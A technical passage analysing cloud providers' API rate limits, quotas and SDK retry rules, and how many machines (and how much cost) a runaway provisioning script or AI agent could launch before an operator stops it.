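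Resource Manager counts each request as one token. The Compute layer usually counts a request as 1 too, but it can count a batch request, such as one to resize a scale set, as several. Microsoft explains that the x-ms-request-charge header shows how much of the applicable limit each request used.

How much protection this gives depends on how many tokens Compute deducts when a scale set is enlarged. If it deducted one token per added machine, a loop that enlarges scale sets could add 1,500 machines at once and then 500 per minute, no more than it could create individually. If adding a hundred machines used only ten tokens, the loop could add 15,000 at once and then 5,000 per minute, as long as the scale sets and the resource quota had room. An operator can find the actual deduction by enlarging a scale set and reading the header.

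### Compute Engine's per-minute quotas

Compute Engine's per-minute request quotas for machines and other regional resources apply to each project in each region. One quota covers requests that read information, and another covers most requests that create, change or delete resources. A client can use both quotas in full at the same time, subject to a combined limit that customers cannot raise.

All programs in the project draw on the same quotas, as do people using the command-line tool or the console. An operator deleting a loop's machines from the console therefore competes with the loop for write quota. EC2 and Azure avoid this by giving deletions separate buckets.

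AI agents draw on these quotas too. According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine release notes*, agents have been able to manage machines and instance groups through a generally available Model Context Protocol (MCP) server since April 2026. MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. Since March 2026, enabling Compute Engine in a project has also enabled this server. Google Cloud states that all applications in a project share its quotas and that use in one project does not affect another, so an agent with its own project cannot use up anyone else's requests.

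Compute Engine refills a quota all at once when a new interval starts, so every program waiting for it can resume at the same moment. If a cleanup script shares the project with a runaway loop, its deletions are most likely to succeed right after the refill, before the loop uses up the quota again.

Google Cloud's *Use simplified API quota metrics in Cloud Monitoring* lists ten older regional quotas that Google has merged into the write quota, including those for snapshots and for connecting machines to load balancers. Google says the merged quotas are higher and easier to manage. However, a loop that creates machines can now use up the requests another program needs to make a snapshot, because both count against the same quota.

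Google's list of these quotas has no default values for regional reads or writes. Customers look up the values for their own projects in the console. The Compute Engine calculations here therefore use *R* for a project's regional write quota per minute.

A customer can request a larger quota in the console, and a program can request one through the Cloud Quotas API, which accepts up to 300 increase requests per project each day. Google decides whether to grant each request.

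### What each Compute Engine request costs

Despite the name "requests per minute", Compute Engine charges some requests more than others. Google Cloud says that the charge depends on the complexity of a request, so that the cost matches the work it causes. These are the charges to the regional write quota that matter most to a provisioning loop:

| Compute Engine request | Charge |
|---|---|
| Create one machine | 6 |
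| Create many machines in bulk | 6 |
| Reserve capacity for future machines | 4 |
| Buy a committed use discount | 3 |
| Create an instance group | 2 |
| Start a stopped machine | 2 |
| Change the size of an instance group | 1 |
| Create a disk | 1 |
| Delete a machine | 1 |

A loop that creates machines one at a time can create at most *R*/6 per minute. An operator can delete six machines with the quota that one creation uses, which partly makes up for having to share the quota with the loop. If *R* were 600, a value chosen for simple arithmetic, the loop could create 100 machines per minute. An operator who got a quarter of the quota could delete 150 per minute, and the loop could then create only 75.

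As on AWS, the amount of quota a request uses does not depend on price. Buying a committed use discount, which obliges the customer to pay for a year or longer, uses half as much quota as creating one machine.

One limit on reads becomes stricter as the number of machines grows. To return a filtered list, Compute Engine must also look through the resources that do not match. If a request filters out more than 10,000 resources, Compute Engine also counts it against a separate limit of 750,000 filtered-out resources per region per minute. The ten-line script requests machines with a tag that none of them have, so the filter excludes every machine the script has created. With 50,000 machines in the region, the script could request only 15 such lists, and therefore launch only 15 more machines, per minute. No one can raise this system limit, but it begins to matter only after the script has launched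 thousands more machines than the twenty its operator wanted.

### The 403 error

Compute Engine's 403 error with the reason "rateLimitExceeded" is unusual for Google Cloud. Other Google Cloud services generally return status 429 when an HTTP request exceeds a quota, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot quota errors*.

Compute Engine also returns 403 when a resource quota is full, but with a different reason, QUOTA_EXCEEDED. A program that checks only the status code cannot distinguish a rate-limit refusal, which will end within a minute, from a quota refusal, which will last until someone makes room in the quota.

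Status 403 normally means that the client lacks permission, and programmers often treat it as final. A simple loop written that way would stop the first time Compute Engine throttled it. Azure's 429 is less likely to stop a loop, because it normally means that the client should slow down. Stopping at a 403 is a side effect of the programmer's error handling, and a program that recognizes "rateLimitExceeded" will wait and continue.

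### Limits on concurrent operations

Compute Engine limits the total number of operations that a project can have in progress in each region, in addition to the default limit of 500 for most types of operation. Google Cloud does not document the separate default limits for creating and deleting individual machines, but customers can look them up in the console.

How much these limits slow a loop depends on how long each operation takes. If a loop starts *v* machines per minute and each takes *d* minutes to create, about *vd* creations are in progress at any time. A loop that starts 100 machines per minute, each taking 30 seconds, has about 50 in progress. If the limit were 500, the loop would reach it at that rate only if each machine took at least five minutes.

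A concurrency limit therefore slows provisioning most when Google's systems are slow or overloaded, and may have no effect when they are running normally. A loop can reach the limit if it sends requests without waiting for the results, but not if it waits for each machine to be ready before requesting the next, because it then never has more than one creation in progress.

Only the response to the client includes the detail CONCURRENT_OPERATIONS_QUOTA_EXCEEDED, which distinguishes this refusal from one for sending requests too fast. The project's audit log records just "Rate Limit Exceeded". Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Compute Engine concurrent operations quota* tells operators working from the log to note the request's type and location, then compare the project's usage with its limits in the console. The cause matters because waiting for the next minute does not help if the earlier operations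 are still running.

### Bulk creation and instance groups on Google Cloud

Google's bulkInsert method creates many machines with one request. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine API . regionInstances* describes a field called "count" that sets the number of machines. Each request uses 6 units of the rate quota, whatever the count, so the quota limits requests rather than machines. A loop that requests *n* machines each time can create up to *nR*/6 machines per minute. In the example with *R* = 600, requesting 100 machines at a time would raise the ceiling from 100 machines per minute to 10,000.

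Compute Engine's rate quota has no equivalent of EC2's resource bucket. Bulk creation is also not listed among the operation types with their own concurrency limits, so the general default of 500 seems to apply. That would make the resource quota the main obstacle to a loop that creates machines in bulk.

Since February 2026, a client creating machines in bulk in a Google Cloud region has been able to list several acceptable machine types, and Compute Engine chooses among them according to available capacity and quota. This helps customers who can use more than one type. But if a runaway loop lists types with separate quotas, it can keep creating machines of other types after it reaches the quota for one.

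Managed instance groups, Google's counterpart to scale sets, use even less quota. By Google's published figures, a request to resize a group uses 1 unit however many machines the group adds. A client can therefore add a hundred machines with a sixth of the quota needed to create one machine directly.

In June 2026, Google made a bulk mode generally available for these groups. In this mode, a group gets all the machines it needs at once or none. Google intends it for jobs that cannot start until every machine is ready. It could also limit the damage from some mistakes, because a request for far more machines than Google can supply should fail completely, whereas an ordinary group might take as many as it can get. It would not stop a loop that enlarges the group in small steps.

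### The three providers compared

| Throttle | Scope | What it counts | Window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS EC2 | Account and region | Requests; also machines when a client launches, starts, stops or deletes them | Token bucket, refill every second | RequestLimitExceeded, status 503 |
| Azure Resource Manager | Principal within a subscription, by region, with a shared limit 15 times as high | Requests | Token bucket, refill every second | Status 429 with Retry-After |
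| Microsoft Compute (Azure) | Subscription and region, with a smaller limit for each machine or scale set | Requests; a batch request can count as several | Token bucket, refill every minute | Status 429 with Retry-After |
| Google Compute Engine, rate quota | Project and region | Requests, weighted by complexity; a bulk request costs the same for any number of machines | Fixed window of one minute | rateLimitExceeded, status 403 |
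| Google Compute Engine, concurrency limit | Project and region, in total and by type of operation | Operations in progress | None; room returns when an operation finishes | rateLimitExceeded, status 403, with a further detail in the response |

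## How many machines a loop can launch under the limits

A loop that launches machines one at a time can start up to 7,205 in an hour on EC2 and about 31,500 on Azure. These totals come from the providers' default limits and the formula *B* + *rt*. They assume that the loop works in one region, starts with full buckets, and retries failed requests. They leave out resource quotas and the provider's supply of hardware, so a real loop may start fewer machines.

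### Totals after a second, a minute and an hour

| Way of launching | 1 second | 1 minute | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2, one machine per request | 7 | 125 | 7,205 |
| EC2, batch requests | 1,002 | 1,120 | 8,200 |
| Azure, one principal, one machine per request | 210 | 800 | 31,500 |
| Azure, the same, with a separate request for each network interface | 105 | 400 | 12,000 to 13,000 |
| Compute Engine, one machine per request, if *R* = 600 | 200 | 200 | 6,100 |
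| Compute Engine, 100 machines per request, if *R* = 600 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 610,000 |

On EC2, the request bucket limits a loop that asks for one machine at a time to 5 + 2 × 3,600 = 7,205 machines in an hour. The resource bucket limits a loop that asks for many at a time to 1,000 + 2 × 3,600 = 8,200. Batching lets a loop launch about nine times as many machines in the first minute, but only 995 more over the whole hour.

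On Azure, Resource Manager's limit is the tighter one at first, and it allows a single principal 200 + 10 × 60 = 800 machines in the first minute. Over an hour, Resource Manager would accept 36,200 requests, but Microsoft Compute accepts only 1,500 + 500 × 60 = 31,500. Compute refills its bucket once a minute, so the total is 31,000 if the hour ends just before a refill.

If the loop sends a separate request for each machine's network interface, the number of machines it can launch in the first minute halves to 400. Over an hour, the limit of 1,000 network writes per five minutes matters more. An hour contains twelve five-minute periods and can overlap a thirteenth, so the table gives a range.

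In a subscription that still has Azure's old hourly allowances, one principal can send all 1,200 of its writes in the first minute, compared with 800 under the new limits, but then has to wait for the next hour. If its requests are spread evenly across three instances of Resource Manager, it can send 3,600. The new limits therefore slow a loop slightly at the start but let it launch about 9 to 26 times as many machines in an hour.

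The number of machines a loop can create on Compute Engine depends on *R*, the project's regional write quota per minute, for which Google Cloud publishes no default. A loop can create *R*/6 single machines in each one-minute quota window. Because any minute can overlap two windows and any hour can overlap 61, the most it can create is *R*/3 in a minute and 61*R*/6 in an hour.

The value of 600 in the table is an illustration. An older version of Google Cloud's page on rate limits listed a limit of 10 requests per second, or 600 per minute, for one group of demanding operations that change network interconnects. The limit on creating machines may have been different, and Google has since raised its limits.

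As the last row of the table shows, the rate quota does little to limit bulk creation, because Google Cloud counts each request as 6 units however many machines it creates. A loop would reach its resource quota or face a hardware shortage long before it had 610,000 machines.

Azure scale sets could produce totals of a similar size. Under Microsoft's published limits, a client can create 375 scale sets at once and 125 per minute after that, or 7,875 in an hour. At 100 machines per set, that would be 787,500 machines. However, Compute can count a batch request as several requests, so the real ceiling may be much lower.

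### The effect of batch size on EC2

A loop can get most of the benefit of batching without very large requests. If each request is for *n* machines, the request bucket allows *n*(5 + 2*t*) machines in *t* seconds and the resource bucket allows 1,000 + 2*t*, so the loop can launch at most the smaller of these two numbers.

| Machines per request | 1 second | 1 minute | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 125 | 7,205 |
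| 2 | 14 | 250 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 70 | 1,120 | 8,200 |
| 200 or more | 1,002 | 1,120 | 8,200 |

A loop that asks for two machines at a time reaches the resource limit after a little over eight minutes, while one that asks for ten reaches it within the first minute. To use all 1,000 tokens immediately, a loop has to ask for at least 200 machines per request, because the request bucket allows only five requests at once.

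In its reference for the launch command, AWS advises customers to split large launches into smaller requests, such as five requests for 100 machines instead of one for 500. A loop that follows this advice can launch 500 machines at once. At this batch size, it must then wait three seconds for the five more request tokens it needs to launch the next 500.

### How long a loop takes to reach its resource quota

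With a resource quota of *Q* machines, the most a loop can hold after *t* seconds is

min(*Q*, *B* + *rt*).

The throttle determines only how long the loop takes to reach *Q*. With a token bucket, this takes (*Q* − *B*)/*r* seconds, or no time if *Q* is no larger than *B*.

| Way of launching | *Q* = 100 | *Q* = 1,000 | *Q* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC2, one machine per request | 48 seconds | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
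| EC2, batch requests | At once | At once | 75 minutes |
| Azure, one principal, one machine per request | At once | 80 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Compute Engine, one machine per request, if *R* = 600 | At once | About 9 minutes | About 99 minutes |

EC2's throttle doesn't protect a customer with a quota of 1,000 machines or fewer from a loop that uses batch requests, because the loop can fill the quota with its first request. The same loop needs an hour and a quarter to fill a quota of 10,000, which is long enough for someone to stop it if they know it is running.

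The throttle therefore helps least where the quota is low. In a new account with a small quota, a loop reaches the quota almost immediately, but it does little damage. If AWS has raised the quota to tens of thousands of machines, the throttle makes the loop take hours to reach it, and that delay matters more because the loop could do far more harm.

EC2 sets its quota in vCPUs, so *Q* depends on the size of the machines the loop launches. A quota of 2,000 vCPUs allows 1,000 machines with two vCPUs each, or 125 with sixteen each. Google Cloud has a quota on CPUs and another on the number of machines in a region, whether or not they are running, which it automatically sets at ten times the CPU quota. A customer with a quota of 100 CPUs can therefore have up to 1,000 machines, but a loop that launches machines with two vCPUs each reaches the CPU quota at 50. For an ordinary runaway loop, the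 CPU quota determines *Q*.

### Regions, accounts and principals

The totals so far are for one region. A deployment script that runs in every region where a company operates can go wrong in all of them, and providers differ in how their limits add up across regions.

| Where the loop works | 1 minute | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 with batch requests, one account, one region | 1,120 | 8,200 |
| EC2 with batch requests, one account, ten regions | 11,200 | 82,000 |
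| EC2 with batch requests, three accounts, ten regions | 33,600 | 246,000 |
| Azure, one principal, one region | 800 | 31,500 |
| Azure, one principal, ten regions | 800 | 36,200 |
| Azure, 15 principals, one region | 2,000 | 31,500 |
| Azure, 15 principals, ten regions | 12,000 | 315,000 |

On EC2 the allowance multiplies by the number of accounts and regions, and on Compute Engine by the number of projects and regions.

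The Azure rows assume that the loop sends all its requests from one place. In that case, adding nine regions increases a single principal's hourly total by only 15 percent, because Resource Manager still limits it. Adding principals in one region increases the first-minute total but not the hourly total, because Compute still limits the subscription. Only a loop with both extra regions and extra principals can launch ten times as many machines in an hour. With 15 principals, it also reaches Microsoft's shared limit for the subscription, so its one-minute total is 12,000 rather than the 20,000 that Compute's ten buckets would allow.

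Resource quotas also apply per region, so a loop in an EC2 account with room for 1,000 machines in each of ten regions can hold 10,000. With batch requests it can launch them all at once, whereas it would need 75 minutes if the same total quota were in a single region.

### The speed of the loop

All these totals assume a loop that sends requests as fast as the provider will accept them, but many loops are slower. A serial script waits for each response before it sends the next request. If it launches one machine per pass and each pass takes at least half a second, EC2 never throttles it.

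If each of the two calls in the ten-line script takes 0.3 seconds, a pass takes 0.6 seconds and the script launches 100 machines per minute. After an hour it has launched 6,000 machines, below the ceiling of 7,205, and its log contains no errors.

The table shows totals for other speeds on EC2, again with one machine per pass.

| Time per pass | Machines in 1 minute | Machines in 1 hour | EC2 refuses requests |
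|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 125 | 7,205 | Yes, within two seconds |
| 0.6 seconds | 100 | 6,000 | Never |
| 5 seconds | 12 | 720 | Never |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 360 | Never |
| 40 seconds | 1 or 2 | 90 | Never |

Azure's limits are even harder for a serial script to reach. Azure Compute refills at 500 tokens per minute, so a script would run short only if it finished each pass in less than 0.12 seconds. On Compute Engine the threshold is 360/*R* seconds, or 0.6 seconds if *R* is 600.

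Some scripts wait until a machine is ready before they launch the next one, so startup time limits how fast they can launch machines. *Making EC2 boot time 8x faster*, a blog post by Depot, which runs software builds on EC2, describes how the company cut its machines' startup time from 40 seconds to 5. The same cut would let a runaway loop of this kind launch 720 machines an hour instead of 90, though both rates are far below EC2's limit.

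Startup times vary with the machine image, so an operator has to measure them to know how fast such a script runs. ADMIN Magazine's *Comparing startup times of Linux distros in the cloud* explains how to do this with ec2-boot-bench, a small program that times EC2 launches, and suggests adding it to a company's automated tests.

A slow serial loop is harmless only if it requests one machine at a time. If the script with the 0.6-second pass requests 100 machines per pass, it launches 1,000 by its tenth pass, less than six seconds after it starts.

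### Agents that launch machines directly and agents that write scripts

An AI agent that launches machines through a tool is also a serial loop, and usually a slow one. For each machine, the model has to generate a request, wait for the tool to send it to the control plane, and read the result before its next step. If this takes ten seconds, the agent can launch 360 machines in an hour, which is about a twentieth of what EC2 would accept and too slow for any provider's throttle to affect.

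Even a slow agent can launch machines quickly by asking for more in each request. At 100 machines every ten seconds, it would pass 1,000 within two minutes, and EC2 wouldn't refuse a request until about the two-minute mark. The agent can also resize an Auto Scaling group or a scale set, which takes one tool call for any number of machines.

The third shortcut is to write and run a script that sends requests in parallel. The agent needs its ten seconds only once, to start the script, and after that the launch rate depends on the script's speed. A script with *w* workers, each taking *L* seconds per machine, launches *w*/*L* machines per second. If each launch takes two seconds, four workers are enough to reach EC2's refill rate, and 17 are enough to reach Azure's. Programmers routinely use that many workers, so a parallel script will usually run into the throttle.

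Several agents working at once have the same effect as several workers. Twenty agents that each launch one machine every ten seconds together launch two per second, which is EC2's sustained rate for an account in one region. At the same pace, about 83 agents would match Azure Compute's refill rate.

The maximum number of machines a loop can hold after *t* seconds therefore depends on three things: the quota, the throttle and the loop's own speed. For a loop with *w* workers that each ask for *n* machines every *L* seconds, it is roughly

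min(*Q*, *B* + *rt*, *wnt*/*L*).

The third term is usually smaller than the second for a serial script or an agent whose tool launches one machine at a time. With parallel scripts and batch requests, the third term grows so fast that the number of machines launched depends on the other two.

### Machine size and cost

All three providers count a request for their largest machine the same as one for their smallest. Compute Engine counts changing an existing machine's type as only 2 units, whether the new type is cheaper or many times more expensive.

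The cost of a runaway loop therefore depends heavily on the size of the machines it launches, which the throttle does not measure. After one minute, a loop that launches single machines on EC2 has at most 125. At illustrative prices of $0.10 an hour for a small machine and $50 an hour for a large one with GPUs, the processors used for AI, those 125 machines would cost $12.50 an hour if small and $6,250 an hour if large.

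The bill also grows faster than the number of machines, because the machines that the loop launched first keep running while it launches more. With a burst of *B* machines and a refill of *r* per hour, a loop that has run for *T* hours has used

*BT* + *rT*²/2

machine-hours. For batch requests on EC2, *B* is 1,000 and *r* is 7,200 per hour.

| Time since start | Machines running | Machine-hours used | Bill at $0.10 an hour | Bill at $50 an hour |
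|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,200 | 4,600 | $460 | $230,000 |
| 2 hours | 15,400 | 16,400 | $1,640 | $820,000 |
| 8 hours | 58,600 | 238,400 | $23,840 | $11.9 million |

Because of the squared term, a loop that runs twice as long costs between three and four times as much. The lower rows of the right-hand column are unrealistic, since AWS is unlikely to have 58,600 large GPU machines free in one region. But a loop can launch ten of the large machines in three seconds, even one at a time, and together they cost $12,000 a day.

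A vCPU quota does allow fewer large machines than small ones. If the small machine has two vCPUs and the large one has 192, a quota of 1,920 vCPUs allows 960 small machines, at a total of $96 an hour, or ten large ones, at a total of $500 an hour. The large machine costs 500 times as much as the small one, but filling the quota with large machines costs only about five times as much per hour as filling it with small ones. The remaining difference comes from the large machine's GPUs, which raise its price without adding vCPUs.

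Once a loop fills its quota of *Q* machines, the bill stops accelerating and rises by the same amount every hour. With a quota of 1,000 small machines, eight hours cost $800, compared with $23,840 under the throttle alone.

### How much time an operator has

Whether these delays help depends on how soon someone notices the loop and stops it. Someone watching the launch might stop the loop in five minutes. If it starts after everyone has gone home, it might run for eight hours or more.

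| Way of launching | After 5 minutes | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| EC2, one machine per request | 605 | 57,605 |
| EC2, batch requests | 1,600 | 58,600 |
| Azure, one principal, one machine per request | 3,200 | 241,500 |
| Compute Engine, one machine per request, if *R* = 600 | 600 | 48,100 |
| An agent that launches one machine every ten seconds | 30 | 2,880 |

If someone stops the loop after five minutes, EC2's throttle limits a parallel loop that requests single machines to 605 machines. Without the throttle, a script that launched 50 machines per second would have 15,000. The throttle does much less against batch requests, because 1,000 of the 1,600 machines are running before anyone could react. Overnight, the throttle still keeps the total far below what the fastest loops could reach, but it allows tens of thousands of machines, which is more than almost any customer would want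 to launch by mistake.

An alarm can help customers react sooner. AWS suggests setting one in CloudWatch, its monitoring service, to warn customers when they approach their request limits. It works best against a fast loop that sends many small requests. The serial script that takes 0.6 seconds per pass uses 83 percent of the refill rate, so an alarm set at 80 percent would catch it. The agent that launches one machine every ten seconds uses 5 percent and would not trigger the alarm. A single request for 1,000 machines would not trigger it either if the alarm counts only requests.

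After stopping the loop, the operator still has to delete the machines it launched, and rate limits slow the deletion. On EC2, a cleanup script can delete 1,000 machines at once and 20 per second after that, so it needs six minutes to delete the 8,200 that a batch loop launches in an hour. On Azure, a principal that deletes machines one at a time faces the same limits as the loop did when it created them. Removing 31,500 machines takes about an hour, and the customer keeps paying for the remaining machines during that time.

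## What SDK retries do to a throttled loop

Most programs leave retries to an SDK (software development kit), the library a provider publishes for each programming language. If a retry succeeds, the SDK may not report the earlier refusal to the program that called it.

### Three scripts under the same throttle

Suppose three runaway scripts each launch one machine per request on EC2 and differ only in what they do after a RequestLimitExceeded error. The exiting script has SDK retries turned off and ends at the first error. The retrying script leaves retries on and ends only if the SDK gives up. The persistent script also catches the SDK's final error and carries on:

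```python
import cloud
while True:
    try:
        cloud.launch_machine(image="worker-image", size="small")
    except cloud.ThrottledError:
        print("throttled, trying again")
```

Programmers often write handlers like this so that one failed request doesn't end a long job. The ten-line script from the beginning has no handler, and Python ends a program when an error isn't caught, so with an ordinary SDK it is a retrying script.

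If each request takes 0.1 seconds, all three can send ten per second. That is fast for a single script, but a few parallel workers can easily reach that rate. The request bucket starts with 5 tokens and gains 2 every second.

| Script | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiting | 5 machines | 5 | 5 |
| Retrying, with AWS's 2026 defaults | Typically a few dozen | No more, if it has ended | No more, if it has ended |
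| Persistent | 125 | 7,205 | 57,605 |

The exiting script launches five machines in half a second and ends at the sixth request. The persistent script launches as many machines as the throttle allows. Waiting doesn't reduce its total, because tokens collect in the bucket during each wait. Under AWS's default rules, a wait lasts at most two seconds and adds at most four tokens, so the bucket never overflows.

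The exiting script stops near the burst capacity only if its request rate is much higher than the refill rate. If it sends *s* requests per second, where *s* is greater than *r*, it launches roughly *Bs*/(*s* − *r*) machines before the first refusal. At 2.1 requests per second, that is about 105 machines. At 2 or fewer, it is never refused and runs as long as the persistent script.

Batch requests also make the burst much larger. A script that requests 200 machines at a time and exits when throttled gets 1,000 before EC2 refuses a request.

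### AWS's 2026 rules for errors and waits

AWS published a common set of retry rules for its SDKs in 2026. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the SDK sorts each failed request into one of three classes. It retries transient errors, such as a dropped connection, after a very short wait, and throttling errors after a longer one. It returns other errors, such as a missing permission or an invalid parameter, to the program without retrying.

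The SDK checks the error code before the HTTP status. The error codes that EC2 and ECS send are both on its throttling list, so the services' different HTTP statuses make no difference to a program that uses the SDK.

The throttling list also includes LimitExceededException, a name that could equally describe an exhausted resource quota. If a service uses it that way, retrying does not help.

After a throttling error, the SDK waits for

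random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, 1 second × 2^*retry*),

where *retry* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. For transient errors, 50 milliseconds takes the place of the 1 second. By default, the SDK makes three attempts in all, so a throttled request waits up to one second, then up to two, for an average total of 1.5 seconds. The 20-second cap applies only if the customer raises the number of attempts, because the formula doesn't reach it until the sixth retry.

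The retrying script stops only if both waits end before EC2 adds more tokens. If the next tokens are *d* seconds away, with *d* no more than 1, and no other program takes them, the probability that the script stops is *d*²/4. When *d* is half a second, that is 1 in 16. At odds like these, the script usually gets past about a dozen refusals and launches a few dozen machines.

With two more attempts, for a total of five, the SDK can wait up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between attempts, and the chance that the four waits total less than *d* is *d*⁴/1,536. For half a second, that is about 1 in 25,000. The retrying script could then run for hours without any error handler. A customer can raise the number of attempts to five with one line in a configuration file.

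An operator may not see the refusals in the script's ordinary log. *Retries*, AWS's guide to retries in Boto3, its main SDK for Python, says that they are logged only at the "debug" level. Each response also includes a count, RetryAttempts, which a program could record. A count repeatedly above zero would show that the script is being throttled even though its requests succeed.

In Boto3, the max_attempts value that turns off retries depends on where it is set. In the configuration file or an environment variable, max_attempts includes the first attempt, so a value of 1 means no retries. In a Config object inside the program, it counts only retries, so a value of 1 allows two attempts. A separate setting, total_max_attempts, always includes the first attempt.

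### The retry budget

The SDK also has a retry budget, which AWS calls a retry quota. This is a token bucket inside the client, separate from EC2's buckets, and it starts with its maximum of 500 tokens. A retry after a throttling error uses 5 tokens, and a retry after a transient error uses 14. If a retry succeeds, the SDK returns the tokens that retry used. A request that succeeds on the first attempt adds 1 token if the bucket isn't full.

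The purpose is to stop retries when most of them are failing. AWS says the budget starts to drain when more than about 32 percent of requests meet sustained throttling, or about 22 percent for transient errors. Both figures follow from the rules if every attempt fails with the same probability *p*. For a retry cost of *c*:

| Outcome of a call | Probability | Change in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt succeeds | 1 − *p* | +1 |
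| The first retry succeeds | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0 |
| The second retry succeeds | *p*²(1 − *p*) | −*c* |
| All three attempts fail | *p*³ | −2*c* |

Gains and losses balance when 1 − *p* = *cp*²(1 + *p*), which gives *p* ≈ 0.32 for *c* = 5 and *p* ≈ 0.22 for *c* = 14.

EC2's limit of 2 launch requests per second is 68 percent of about 3. So if refusals fall at random, a client that sends more than about 3 launch requests per second, including retries, will eventually use up its retry budget, while a slower loop can keep retrying indefinitely.

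### When EC2 refuses every call

If EC2 refuses every request the persistent script sends, each call makes three attempts, and its two retries together use 10 tokens. The third refusal uses none, because the SDK checks the number of attempts before it checks the budget. After 50 failed calls the budget is empty.

From then on the SDK never blocks a first attempt, but it makes only one attempt per call and returns any error without waiting. The persistent script catches the error and immediately calls again, so it now calls faster than before.

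| | Requests per call | Average time per call | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the budget lasts | 3 | 1.8 seconds | 1.7 |
| After the budget is empty | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 10 |

The 50 calls take about 90 seconds, and then the request rate rises sixfold. The higher rate doesn't let the script launch more machines, because EC2's buckets refill at the same pace however many requests arrive. The extra requests add load to EC2 and compete with requests from other programs in the account.

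Batch requests can cause a long run of refusals like this. A script that asks for 200 machines at a time empties the resource bucket with its first five requests, and at 2 tokens per second the bucket needs 100 seconds to hold another 200. AWS doesn't specify whether EC2 refuses a request that it cannot fill completely, but if it does, every call in those 100 seconds fails. The retrying script then stops at 1,000 machines, because its waits total at most three seconds. The persistent script uses up its retry budget after about 90 seconds, calls ten times per second until EC2 accepts a request, and begins the next 100-second refill with almost no budget. Over an hour it still launches about 8,200 machines, the same as a script that waits for each refill before calling again.

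AWS warned of the same effect in polling loops, which repeatedly ask a service whether any work has arrived. It said in its May 2026 announcement of the new rules that an empty budget can make these loops "tighten", which uses processor time on the client and adds load on the service. The new rules therefore make the SDK wait before it returns the error, even when it has no budget left for a retry. But this wait applies to only four operations, such as receiving messages from a queue, and RunInstances isn't one of them.

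The retry budget usually belongs to one client object in one running program, and AWS says that separate processes do not share it. A script that creates a new client on every pass therefore starts each pass with 500 tokens. An AI agent that launches machines through AWS's command-line interface (CLI) also starts each command with a full budget, because each command runs as a new process, and two retries per command are too few to use it up.

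### Older defaults

Before the 2026 rules, the defaults depended on the programming language, and several SDKs used an older mode that AWS calls legacy. In Boto3, legacy mode makes five attempts, instead of the three under the new rules. Its list of throttling errors does not include RequestLimitExceeded, but it retries any response with status 503, regardless of the error code, so it still retries requests that EC2 throttles.

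According to AWS's Java SDK guide, legacy mode allows four attempts, and retries after throttling use no retry tokens. AWS's Kotlin SDK guide lists very different values.

| Rules | Attempts | Longest first wait after throttling | Budget cost per throttling retry | Refused calls that empty a budget of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 standard | 3 | 1 second | 5 | 50 |
| Java, legacy | 4 | 0.5 seconds | 0 | Never |
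| Kotlin, older standard | 3 | 0.01 seconds | 10 | 25 |

AWS deprecated legacy mode in Java because, in its experience, the mode fails to protect services from retry storms, in which retries from many clients pile up. A single persistent script, though, can send fewer requests in legacy mode. Throttling never empties the retry budget in that mode, so the SDK keeps waiting between attempts. If those waits average half their maximum, the script sends about two requests per second when every request is refused. The new rules let it send ten per second once the budget is empty.

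With the older Kotlin values, a script that retries behaves almost like one that exits when refused. The second wait is at most 15 milliseconds, so the two waits total at most 25 milliseconds. The example script is first refused half a second before the next tokens arrive, so it uses up its three attempts well before then and ends with five machines.

The Kotlin SDK also handles an empty retry budget differently. According to the AWS guide, it raises a client-side error, "Retry capacity exceeded", which is a different type from the service's error. A persistent script that catches only the service's errors would end at that point, perhaps after about ten seconds at ten requests per second. The loop would stop only because of how the programmer wrote the error handling, as with a program that treats Google's 403 as final.

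Two settings in the Kotlin SDK could turn the token budget into a hard limit on requests. By default, a first attempt uses no tokens and a successful one adds 1. If a programmer changed the settings so that a first attempt used 1 token and a success added none, the client would run out after at most 500 requests of any kind, and the budget would not refill by itself. However, AWS advises against changing these settings in normal use, and a new client object would start with a full budget.

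### Who has the new defaults

AWS had earlier planned to change the default retry mode in its older SDKs from legacy to standard on July 31, 2025, but postponed the change after finding "potential concerns", which it did not describe. In May 2026 it released the new rules as a setting customers could opt in to. It then made them the default from November 10, 2026, and removed the opt-in setting, noting that availability varies by SDK.

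Eight SDKs and tools had supported the option from the first day: Java, Boto3, .NET, PowerShell, JavaScript, PHP, Kotlin and Rust. Swift, Ruby, Go, C++ and the CLI were to follow. All of the first eight except Kotlin were therefore best placed to switch in November. *Announcement*, a notice to Kotlin SDK users, tentatively scheduled the new default for version 1.8.0 in the first quarter of 2027. That version and date no longer match, because an AWS release table shows the Kotlin SDK already at version 1.8.14 on July 24, 2026.

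Much of the change had already happened in the CLI. AWS's CLI guide says that version 2 uses standard mode with three attempts, although the May announcement lists the CLI among the tools that defaulted to legacy. Version 1 uses legacy mode with five attempts.

A new default reaches a program only when someone updates its SDK, so an old provisioning script on a forgotten server keeps its old retry rules. Even after an update, settings a programmer chose explicitly stay in force, and customers whose SDK still has legacy mode can return to it by setting one environment variable.

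The new default is an improvement for stopping a runaway Python script with no error handler, because the script fails after three attempts instead of five. For the same reason, AWS warns customers that a program that relied on many retries to succeed may now report more errors. The change has the opposite effect in Kotlin, where waits of up to one and two seconds give EC2 time to add tokens, so a retrying script that used to end almost immediately can now continue.

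### Adaptive mode

In adaptive mode, an SDK can delay first attempts as well as retries. The client tracks how many of its requests the service throttles and adjusts its sending rate to stay just below the limit. AWS recommends the mode for programs that call one operation at high volume and can tolerate delays, such as AI workloads. AWS does not recommend it as a general default, and the Boto3 guide still labels it experimental.

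Adaptive mode fixes the problem of the tight outer loop, because the client keeps waiting even when the retry budget is empty. But it doesn't reduce the number of machines launched by much. The client adjusts its request rate toward the highest rate the service will accept, which on EC2 is the refill rate, so the persistent script would still launch close to 7,200 machines in an hour. It would also receive fewer errors, so an alarm that counts throttling errors would be less likely to go off.

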